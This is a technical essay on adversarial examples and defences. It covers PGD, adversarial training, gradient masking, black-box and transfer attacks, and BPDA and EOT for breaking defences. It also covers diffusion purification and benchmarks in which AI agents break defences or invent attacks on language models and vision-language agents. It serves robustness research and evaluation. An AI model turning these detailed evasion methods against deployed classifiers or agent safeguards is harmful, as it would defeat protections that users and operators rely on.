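A linear classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and picks a label according to whether the score is above zero. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this rise grows in proportion to n, while the change to each input stays at ε.

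If ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the attacker can move the score by 0.0006 with two inputs and by 0.96 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically move the CIFAR-10 score by about 0.017, or 55 times less. Whether 0.96 is enough to flip the label depends on how far the score was from zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. This ε limits changes to a quarter of the brightness range, so they were visible, but people could still read the digits. The one-step attack is exact for this model because the loss depends on the input only through the score.

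They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave almost linearly, but the evidence supports this less well. A ReLU network is linear only within a region where the same neurons stay on. The experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. So the network usually isn't linear between the two images. The adding-up argument may still explain much of the damage, since a slope can change slightly at each boundary and keep its sign.

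Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network classified as, say, a cat with at least 90% probability, and estimated how many dimensions that set spreads across. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. They also found that, across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. However, the measurement is partly circular, because each sample began as random noise and was changed only until the network was confident. A high count is therefore partly a result of small changes being able to fool the network from almost any starting point.

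### Repeated steps

Since the gradient changes as the input moves, an attacker can do better by taking several small steps and recomputing it each time. This attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(dL/dx at xₜ))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The clip operation is the projection, which moves any entry that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255.

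At the input (1, 2), the extra steps make no difference. Both hidden neurons stay on everywhere within 0.1 of that input, so the gradient's signs never change and PGD again ends at (0.9, 2.1).

For the input (1, 0.95), again with target 1, the second hidden neuron receives −0.05 and is off, and both entries of the input gradient are negative. One step moves the input to (0.9, 0.85) and raises the loss from 0.034 to 0.057. Small steps from the same point end in the same place, because the second neuron never switches on. But if the attacker first jumps to a random allowed point, such as (0.95, 1), the second neuron is on and the x₂ entry of the gradient becomes positive. The steps then lead to (0.9, 1.05), where the loss is 0.096.

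This is why PGD usually begins at a random point, and why careful attackers run it several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their search could have missed a few isolated points with much higher loss.

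### The worst case doesn't depend on the gradient

An attack shows that one bad alteration exists. To measure the weakness itself, Mądry and colleagues use the adversarial risk:

ρ(θ) = E [ max L(θ, x + η, y) ]

The maximum is over every alteration η within the limit, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and E averages over the data. The formula gives the average loss when each input is altered in the allowed way that makes the loss largest.

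The formula for the worst-case loss contains the model, the data and the limit ε, but no gradient, so that loss is the same whether or not anyone computes one. For the input (1, 2) with ε = 0.1, the network is linear across the allowed square, so the loss is highest at a corner. An attacker who can only run the network forwards can try all four corners, where the losses are 0.58, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.43, and find the worst case of 0.75.

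For a CIFAR-10 image the allowed box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, far too many to try. The input gradient picks out a promising corner in one backward pass, and this saving in search is its whole value to the attacker. (Attacks that do without the gradient also get by with far fewer trials than there are corners.)

Robust accuracy is the matching score for classifiers, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed alteration. Nobody can check every alteration, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly under all of them. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the result is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might make the model mislabel some of those inputs.

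### Training on adversarial examples

If the weakness is in the model, the defender has to change the model. Adversarial training does this by choosing parameters that make the adversarial risk small. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attack, a search for the worst alteration of each training input, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the altered inputs.

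In the example network, the gradient for the hidden weights W₁ at the altered input (0.9, 2.1) has the rows (−0.55, −1.29) and (1.10, 2.57). One training step, which subtracts a tenth of this gradient from W₁, raises the output at (1, 2) from 0 to 0.78. The worst allowed input is still (0.9, 2.1), but the loss there drops from 0.75 to 0.09. The defence reduces the attack's damage without hiding the input gradient. Anyone with the weights can compute the new one, about (−0.36, 0.09), and following it still leads to the worst point.

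Much of that improvement comes from fitting one example better, since an ordinary training step of the same size would also have lowered the worst-case loss, to 0.17. The two methods differ more once the network gets (1, 2) exactly right. Ordinary training then has a zero gradient and stops, even if the output still varies widely for nearby inputs. Adversarial training continues as long as some allowed alteration causes a loss.

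Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step examples and cut a digit classifier's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But resistance to one-step attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to repeated ones, so Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead, and most later work has followed them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual with ten attack steps per image.

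### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the standard ranking of models by robust accuracy. It scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that includes versions of PGD, and lowers the score if anyone finds a better attack. It generally admits only models with usable input gradients, so a model can't score well just by making those gradients useless. The table shows the leading models by best-known robust accuracy, beside ordinary ones.

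| Benchmark and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | MIMIR (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

In 2018 the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 47%, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) listed for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Stronger attacks have since lowered that model's accuracy to 44.04%.

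Progress has slowed. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the Bartoldson model in first place on CIFAR-10.

Some sources give a higher record. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to the Bartoldson model that replaces any internal value close to its average with the average. It reported 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 62.12% on ImageNet with a different base model. However, the operation passes back no gradient in the range it flattens, and AutoAttack wasn't designed for that. RobustBench lists 73.10% for the CIFAR-10 model under an attack adapted to it, slightly below the 73.71% of the model without the operation. The ImageNet figure fell to 58.92%. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score and so still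 puts MeanSparse first.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture and found the robust models 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The ImageNet leader in the table is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on unaltered images only because it is a much larger and newer network.

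Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their CIFAR-10 model. They predicted from a series of smaller runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much data and computation developers used with the same methods. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

They also ran a small study in which people scored about 90% on images altered to fool the model. For roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted; in one case people disagreed about whether the picture still showed a horse. A model that kept the old label on such an image would count as robust on the benchmark, though it would arguably be wrong. Some of the remaining gap to 100% therefore comes from the definition of robustness, which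 assumes that no alteration within ε can change what a picture shows.

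## Gradient masking and attacks that do without the gradient

PGD works only if the input gradient points towards higher loss. Some defences make that gradient unreliable without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. A model defended this way has high robust accuracy when tested with PGD alone, but a better attack lowers it.

### Three reasons for a missing gradient

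The gradient may be small because the model is stable. The loss then hardly changes anywhere within the limit ε, and the small gradient accurately reflects how little there is for an attacker to find. Adversarially trained models come closest to this. Eleven of the robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still classified between 42% and 56% of images correctly after 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradient, lowered these figures by only another 2 to 6 points. If bad gradients had been holding PGD back, AutoAttack would probably have lowered them much further.

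A defence can also leave the gradient intact but hide it from the attacker. A prediction service does this by keeping the weights private, and some hardware does it by running part of the model in a protected area of the user's own device. Hiding the gradient doesn't change the model's answers, so any input that fooled the model still does.

The gradient can also be broken, so that an attacker who has the weights and runs the backward pass gets zeros or misleading numbers. Rounding alone can cause this. The example network's output can be read as a score s, with any positive score counting as a yes. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities, here with the sigmoid p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and train on cross-entropy, which is −log p when the right answer is yes. The derivative of that loss with respect to the score is p − 1. At the input (2, 1), the score is 1.25 and p is 0.78, so the derivative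 is −0.22. Multiplying it by the slopes of the score, (0.5, 0.25), gives an input gradient of about (−0.11, −0.06).

Multiplying every score by 50 doesn't change its sign, so every input keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But the score at (2, 1) becomes 62.5, and p falls short of 1 by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer stores p as exactly 1, and the input gradient comes out as (0, 0). The true gradient is around 10⁻²⁶ and has the right signs. PGD uses only the signs, so it would have worked if the computer had kept them.

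An attacker who knows about the multiplication can undo it by dividing the score by 50. They can also follow the score's gradient instead of the loss's, since the score's gradient is now (25, 12.5), which is too large to round to zero.

### Measuring the gradient from outside

An attacker with black-box access can measure the input gradient by finite differences, varying one input entry at a time and seeing how the loss changes. This takes four queries for the example network at (1, 2) with target 1.

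| Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 2) | 0.015 | 0.4851 |
| (0.99, 2) | −0.015 | 0.5151 |
| (1, 2.01) | −0.0075 | 0.5075 |
| (1, 1.99) | 0.0075 | 0.4925 |

The inputs in the first pair are 0.02 apart, so the slope along x₁ is (0.4851 − 0.5151) / 0.02 = −1.5. The second pair gives a slope along x₂ of (0.5075 − 0.4925) / 0.02 = 0.75. The attacker has found the same gradient as the backward pass, (−1.5, 0.75), without seeing any of the weights.

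Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per entry. One gradient for a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 6,144 queries, and ten steps of PGD take 61,440. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so one gradient takes about 300,000 queries.

Random directions make better use of each query because they change every entry at once. The attacker picks a random direction, measures the slope of the loss along it with two queries, and multiplies the direction by that slope. In the example, the slope along (1, 1) is −0.75, which gives (−0.75, −0.75). The slope along (1, −1) is −2.25, which gives (−2.25, 2.25). The average is (−1.5, 0.75). With thousands of entries and only a few dozen directions, the average is noisy, but the attack only needs enough of the signs to be right.

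Other attacks search for an adversarial image without using the gradient. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image, fewer than central finite differences need for one CIFAR-10 gradient.

A service can reveal less by returning only a label. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, consider a classifier that answers just "airplane" where it used to answer "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the answer, so there is no slope to measure. The classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before, but the attacker has fewer clues for finding those pictures.

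An attacker can find adversarial examples from labels alone. Suppose again that the example network answers yes for any output above −0.1. The input (1, 2) gets a yes and (0, 3) gets a no, so the answer changes somewhere on the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half where the answer changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length, at about (0.956, 2.044), which is within the limit ε = 0.1 of (1, 2). For an image, the first crossing is usually much too far from the original. The attacker then queries random points near the crossing to learn which way the boundary runs, and moves along it towards the original image.

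The attacker needs more queries when the input has more entries, and fewer when the limit ε is looser. A robust model takes more queries because fewer alterations fool it. The attacker also needs more queries to get one particular wrong label, or when the service returns only labels or coarsely rounded scores. If the service adds randomness to its answers, the attacker has to repeat each query and average the results.

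### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the hidden one. They compute adversarial examples with the surrogate's input gradient and submit them to the target. Goodfellow and Papernot report that the target very often misclassifies these examples too. An attacker without a suitable model can train one to imitate the target, using the labels the target gives to chosen inputs.

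The surrogate doesn't have to match the target closely. A surrogate whose input gradient at (1, 2) is (−0.9, 0.2) has quite different slopes from the example network, but the signs agree, so the attack produces the same altered input, (0.9, 2.1).

Transfer attacks also work against models with broken gradients. Phones and other small devices often run quantised networks, which store numbers coarsely to save memory. The rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack fails. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says this failure gives a false sense of security. Attackers can craft adversarial examples on a full-precision copy, and these often have a higher success rate against the quantised network than against a full-precision one.

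### Going through the broken step

An attacker who has the weights can usually repair the gradient instead of estimating it. Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard repair for steps without a useful derivative, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

Suppose a defence rounds every input entry to one decimal place before the example network receives it. The backward pass multiplies by the derivative of the rounding, which is zero, and returns (0, 0). Since rounding changes a number very little, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that it did nothing. This gives (−1.5, 0.75) at (1, 2), and one step leads to (0.9, 2.1) as before. Rounding leaves that input alone, so the loss still rises to 0.75. (Finite differences with steps of 0.01 would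 find no slope, since 1.01 and 0.99 both round to 1. Steps of 0.1 would recover the right gradient.)

Rounding to whole numbers would undo this attack, because (0.9, 2.1) becomes (1, 2) again. It would also create new weak points, since moving x₁ from 1.45 to 1.55 would change what the network receives from 1 to 2.

The attack has to keep the real step in the forward pass and use the stand-in only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. The stand-in also has to resemble the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a stand-in returning its input unchanged works against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean picture almost unchanged, but works much less well against defences that redraw the picture.

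Some defences act at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Suppose the example network switches off one of its two hidden neurons at random on each run and doubles the other. At (1, 2), the runs that keep the first neuron give an output of 2 and an input gradient of (1, 0.5). The runs that keep the second give an output of −2 and an input gradient of (−6, 6). An attacker who sees only the first kind of run will raise both inputs, which increases the average loss from 2.5 to about 2.6. An attacker who uses the average of the two gradients, (−2.5, 3.25), will lower x₁ and raise x₂, which increases the average loss to about 3.1. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this averaging in 2017 as expectation over transformation (EOT). When there are many possible random choices, the attacker averages over a sample of them at each step.

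### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Nine papers there reported, without a mathematical proof, that their defences resisted white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partly, under the same limits on the attacker that the original papers had set.

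| Defence | What it does | Way round | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie oddly far from their neighbours | High-confidence examples that ignore the detector | 5% |
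| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | EOT | 0% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the image at random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Repairs the image with a generative model | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Redraws the image with a generative model | BPDA | 55% |

Several of the papers proposing these defences considered stronger attacks but ruled them out as impractical. The randomisation paper called attacking over many more random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack. Averaging gradients over the random choices reduced this to 0%. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole defence, because the gradients vanish over its many steps. BPDA doesn't need those gradients because it skips the steps in the backward pass.

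Thermometer encoding had looked best when combined with adversarial training, with 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA cut this to 30%, which is worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original paper had already reported a sign of this weakness. Examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, so an attacker without the weights did better than one with them.

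Defense-GAN survived in part because it searches imperfectly for the generated image closest to its input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that its generator could reproduce exactly, so a perfect search would have returned them unchanged and the defence would have scored 0%. The actual search sometimes returns a different image. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training.

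### Tests for masking

From these cases Athalye and colleagues drew five warning signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients.

- A one-step attack beats a repeated one. Repeated steps should do at least as well, unless they get stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does and more.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration sometimes fails, although it could simply replace the picture with another.
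- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success.

The classifier with the multiplied score shows several of these. PGD starting at (2, 1) gets a zero gradient and never moves, however large ε is. A random search with ε = 1.1 would eventually land near (0.9, 2.1), where the answer is no.

The list became a standard checklist, and researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with ε = 4/255, an adversarially trained network without the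 noise scored 50.9% under PGD. Adding the noise raised this to 60.6%, but the score fell to 44.5% when the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 runs, so the noise had made the network slightly weaker. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests, and expect some masking to go undetected even then.

Current evaluations therefore combine several attacks that fail for different reasons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the four in AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using differences between scores, which don't saturate in the same way. The third looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and the fourth is Square Attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy for all but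 one, often by more than ten points.

AutoAttack is fixed, so a defence can still defeat it in a way its creators didn't foresee. An adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it, is a stronger test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a study of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, in which adaptive attacks broke all of them. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, while no number of failed attacks can prove that a defence works.

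### Ballot readers that mask by accident

Gradient masking can occur in a model that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They studied an attacker who controls the printing and adds a faint pattern to empty bubbles so that the counting machine reads them as votes.

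Standard attacks failed on several models. A ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles gave a zero input gradient on the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test images, for the same reason as the score multiplied by 50. The network's last layer gives one score for "marked" and one for "blank", and the gradient starts from the difference between the resulting probabilities and the right answer. For one marked bubble, the scores were 49.2 and −48.6, so the computer stored the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, and the difference was zero. For a similar-looking bubble, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was not zero.

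Mahmood and colleagues then changed the attack to use the difference between the two scores instead of the cross-entropy. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-20 under both attacks.

| Training images | What the attack follows | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 0% |
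| Plain and borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Plain and borderline marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255 the attacker may repaint the whole image, so any accuracy above zero is a sign of a failing attack. The network trained on borderline marks also seemed to become more robust as the limit grew, which is the fifth warning sign. The useful attack shows that the two networks were very different. The one trained on plain bubbles really was stable against small changes, and the other had no resistance at all. The zero gradients had hidden both facts. (The stable network isn't a solution for elections, because it misreads over a fifth of images once borderline marks are included.)

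An inflated score could matter here, because an attack can change an election result even if the machine misreads only a small share of ballots. Mahmood and colleagues worked through an example of a race with a 2% margin in which 12% of voters make no choice. If every ballot carried the pattern and the machine misread one in ten, the loser would win.

Masking can also occur in adversarial training. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found it in 2025 in TRADES, a widely used variant, at certain batch sizes and learning rates. Training with noise added for privacy can also cause masking.

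### The dispute over purification

The hardest cases today are purification defences, which clean an image before the classifier receives it. The best known use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The defence adds enough noise to obscure the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the leading version, DiffPure, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. It checked for masking by running Square Attack separately. This did less damage than the gradient attacks, so this sign of masking was absent, but the gradients were approximate. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles to attacking such a defence: gradients that vanish or explode over the many steps, the memory needed to store them all, and the randomness of the noise.

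Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the memory problem. Their attack saves only the picture and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards, recomputing each step, differentiating it exactly and discarding it before moving to the next, so memory for the calculation doesn't grow with the number of steps. With exact gradients averaged over 20 runs, the accuracy of DiffPure's approach fell to 42.75%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier re-evaluation that measured it at 45.83%.

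The remaining accuracy of about 43% is well above the 0% of an undefended classifier, but researchers disagree about how much of it reflects real robustness. Part of the difficulty is that the defence can give a different answer each time it runs, which makes it hard to score. Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each altered image. With only one purification, their attack looked three points weaker and the older DiffAttack method looked six points stronger. Counting an image as broken if any run misclassifies it would overstate the attack's strength.

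*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, reduces the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes that look natural, so the purifier doesn't remove them as noise. It limits how different the picture can look instead of limiting each pixel's change to ε, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 42.75%. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier, which held up substantially better in a test on only 64 images. Given the field's history, there is reason to wait until other researchers have attacked it.

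Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, argue that some purification provides real protection. They studied defences that compress an image and rebuild it, some of which invent realistic detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression lost. They attacked each defence with exact gradients and several adaptive methods, including BPDA with a neural network trained to imitate the defence. On ImageNet with ε = 8/255, an ordinary classifier behind JPEG had 0.2% accuracy. Behind CRDR, a learned compressor, it had 8.6% at the low-realism setting and 21.2% at the high-realism setting.

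Räber and colleagues conclude that realism helps and that masking doesn't explain the gain. Their comparison supports the first claim better than the second. They mostly ran ten steps of PGD, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and a longer attack might reduce the gain. Even if it didn't, the defence is weak, because the model still gets four images out of five wrong.

Similar defences now protect AI agents that read web pages as images. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, cite a test on Qwen3-VL, an openly published model that reads images and text. JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but it rose again to 53.3% when the attacker accounted for the compression. Lin and colleagues' own evaluation is an example of careful current practice. They use BPDA for steps that have no derivative, run the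 attack three times as long to see whether it has stopped improving, and check that accuracy doesn't rise when the perturbation limit does.

### Defences that AI agents can break

Breaking a defence has traditionally taken an expert, and many published defences have never faced a serious attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the work. The agent gets a defence's description and code and has to produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The benchmark has 75 defences, of which 24 are clean, simplified versions from a teaching course and 51 are the original research code. To collect the research code, the researchers filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code, and could get only 46 of those to run.

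In the final version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 30% of the real ones, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. Newer models have since done better than all of these, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

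The benchmark measures more than skill with gradients, because gradient-free search is enough to break many of the defences. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. A successful attack breaks the code as the researchers ran it, which may not be the strongest version of the defence.

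Agents have also begun to invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that wrote new gradient-based attack algorithms for language models, which beat the best existing ones. The paper argues that defences should at least withstand automated attacks of this kind.

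## Why secrecy removes one harm and not the other

Both gradients depend on the model's parameters and on a data point, but the two attackers start with different information. In a gradient inversion attack, the server has the parameters but not the data point, so the parameter gradient gives it information about the data point. Someone crafting an adversarial example already has the data point and uses the input gradient to see which way to change it, which they would otherwise have to find by searching.

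An attacker who has the weights can compute the input gradient, so a defender can hide it only by hiding part of the model. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) presents a way to hide input gradients on a client's device. If a layer multiplies its input by W, the derivative of its output with respect to its input is W, so the method must also hide the first layers' weights. It hides those layers' outputs too, because they could help an attacker work out the weights.

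### One word in a language model

Suppose a phone trains a language model on a one-word review, "awful". Let E be the model's embedding table, with one row per word. The input x is a one-hot list, with a 1 in the position of the word used and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the table picks out that word's row, e = Eᵀx. If h is the derivative of the loss with respect to e, then

dL/dE = xhᵀ  and  dL/dx = Eh

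The formulas are the same as for the first layer, with Eᵀ as the weights and h as the local error. The parameter gradient xhᵀ is zero except in the row of the word used, as with the typed words that McMahan and colleagues described, while the input gradient Eh has one number for every word in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model knows four words and rates a review by computing y = e₁ − 0.5e₂, where a negative y means a bad review. For "awful", y is −1.5. If the target is −2 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to (e₁, e₂) is h = 0.5 · (1, −0.5) = (0.5, −0.25).

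| Word | Row of E | Row of the parameter gradient | Entry in the input gradient | Output for this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (−1, 1) | (0.5, −0.25) | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| bad | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | −0.625 | −1.25 |
| dreadful | (−0.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| lovely | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |

A server that sees the parameter gradient only has to look for the row that isn't zero. The numbers in that row don't matter, because its position gives the word away. (Some models reuse the table to predict the next word. That puts non-zero numbers in the other rows too, and the server needs a less direct test.)

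Suppose an attacker wrote the review and wants the model to classify it as good without changing its meaning. The predicted change in the loss from swapping one word for another is the new word's entry in the input gradient minus the old word's. "Lovely" has the highest entry but the opposite meaning. Of the two near-synonyms, "bad" has a predicted rise of 0.125 and "dreadful" 0.875. The attacker picks "dreadful", and the output becomes 0.25, which is classified as a good review. The loss actually rises by about 2.4, because linear estimates are inaccurate for changes as large as a word swap, but the estimate still ranks the words correctly.

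Without the input gradient, the attacker could submit the other three words and look at the answers. This is harder for longer texts. Ten words with 20 synonyms each give about 10¹³ combinations, so the gradient saves a lot of work. But the attacker can always use the model's answer to check a guess. A server without the parameter gradient can also list the four words, but it cannot check which of them the client typed.

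Whether a gradient is evidence or a search tool depends on what the person looking at it already knows. Someone who had the model, the target and the input gradient, but not the word, could compute the input gradient for all four words and find that only "awful" matches. For them, the input gradient would be evidence. This rarely comes up, because the person who computes an input gradient normally supplied the input.

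### The two arguments

The argument that secrecy works for parameter gradients runs as follows.

1. The harm is that the attacker learns the private data x.
2. The attacker's only access to x is the message that the client sends.
3. If the message is independent of x, seeing it doesn't change how likely any value of x is.
4. So an attacker who receives such a message knows only what they knew before.

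Independent means that every x would lead to each possible message with the same probability. The third step then follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of x after seeing a message m:

P(x | m) = P(x) · P(m | x) / P(m)

Under independence P(m | x) equals P(m), so the fraction is 1 and P(x | m) = P(x).

A phone could achieve this by numbering the four words from 0 to 3 in the order of the table and adding a random number from 0 to 3, starting again at 0 after 3. For "awful", which is 0, it might add 3 and send 3. The server can't distinguish this from "bad" plus 2, "dreadful" plus 1 or "lovely" plus 0, however much computing power it has. If "awful" was twice as likely as "bad" given what the server already had, it still is after the message arrives. The message is also useless for training, so practical protocols have to reveal something to the server, usually a sum over many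 clients.

The argument that secrecy fails for input gradients has a different shape.

1. The harm is that the model errs on an altered input. Whether such an input exists depends on the model, the right answers and the limit ε.
2. Hiding the input gradient changes none of these.
3. So the adversarial examples are still there.
4. An attacker can find them without the gradient.
5. So the harm remains too.

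The first three steps are hard to dispute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, stress that a gradient attack can fail against a masked model even when the space of adversarial alterations has not shrunk. The fourth is an empirical claim that held for most of the masked models described above but is not guaranteed to hold for every model. All the serious objections are to this step.

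### Is the message the only way to learn the data?

In federated learning, hiding the message that carries a client's gradient doesn't keep the gradient secret, because the server also gets the trained model. Suppose a weight is 2, the step size is 0.1 and the only client's gradient for that weight is 1. The new weight is 2 − 0.1 · 1 = 1.9. Anyone with both versions can compute (2 − 1.9) / 0.1 = 1, however well the client hid the message. With several clients, the same calculation gives their average gradient, which was the starting point for the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.

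"The message" also has to include everything the client sends. If a client encrypts its gradient but returns its batch normalisation statistics unencrypted, the server still receives exact averages computed from the client's data.

One could repair the argument by also requiring the released model to be independent of x, but then training on x would have no effect on the model. A client that contributes anything therefore has to accept some dependence. The realistic aim is to limit it, and Goodfellow and Papernot see promise in differential privacy because it gives theoretical reasons why certain training algorithms can stop attackers from recovering sensitive information from the finished model.

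A client's gradient contains all the information about its data that its update can pass on, and anything the server computes from that gradient contains no more. If the server sees only a model that many clients have changed, each client's contribution is usually much harder to separate out. Keeping individual gradients secret therefore removes the leak through each client's message, but not any leak through the model.

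### Kerckhoffs's principle

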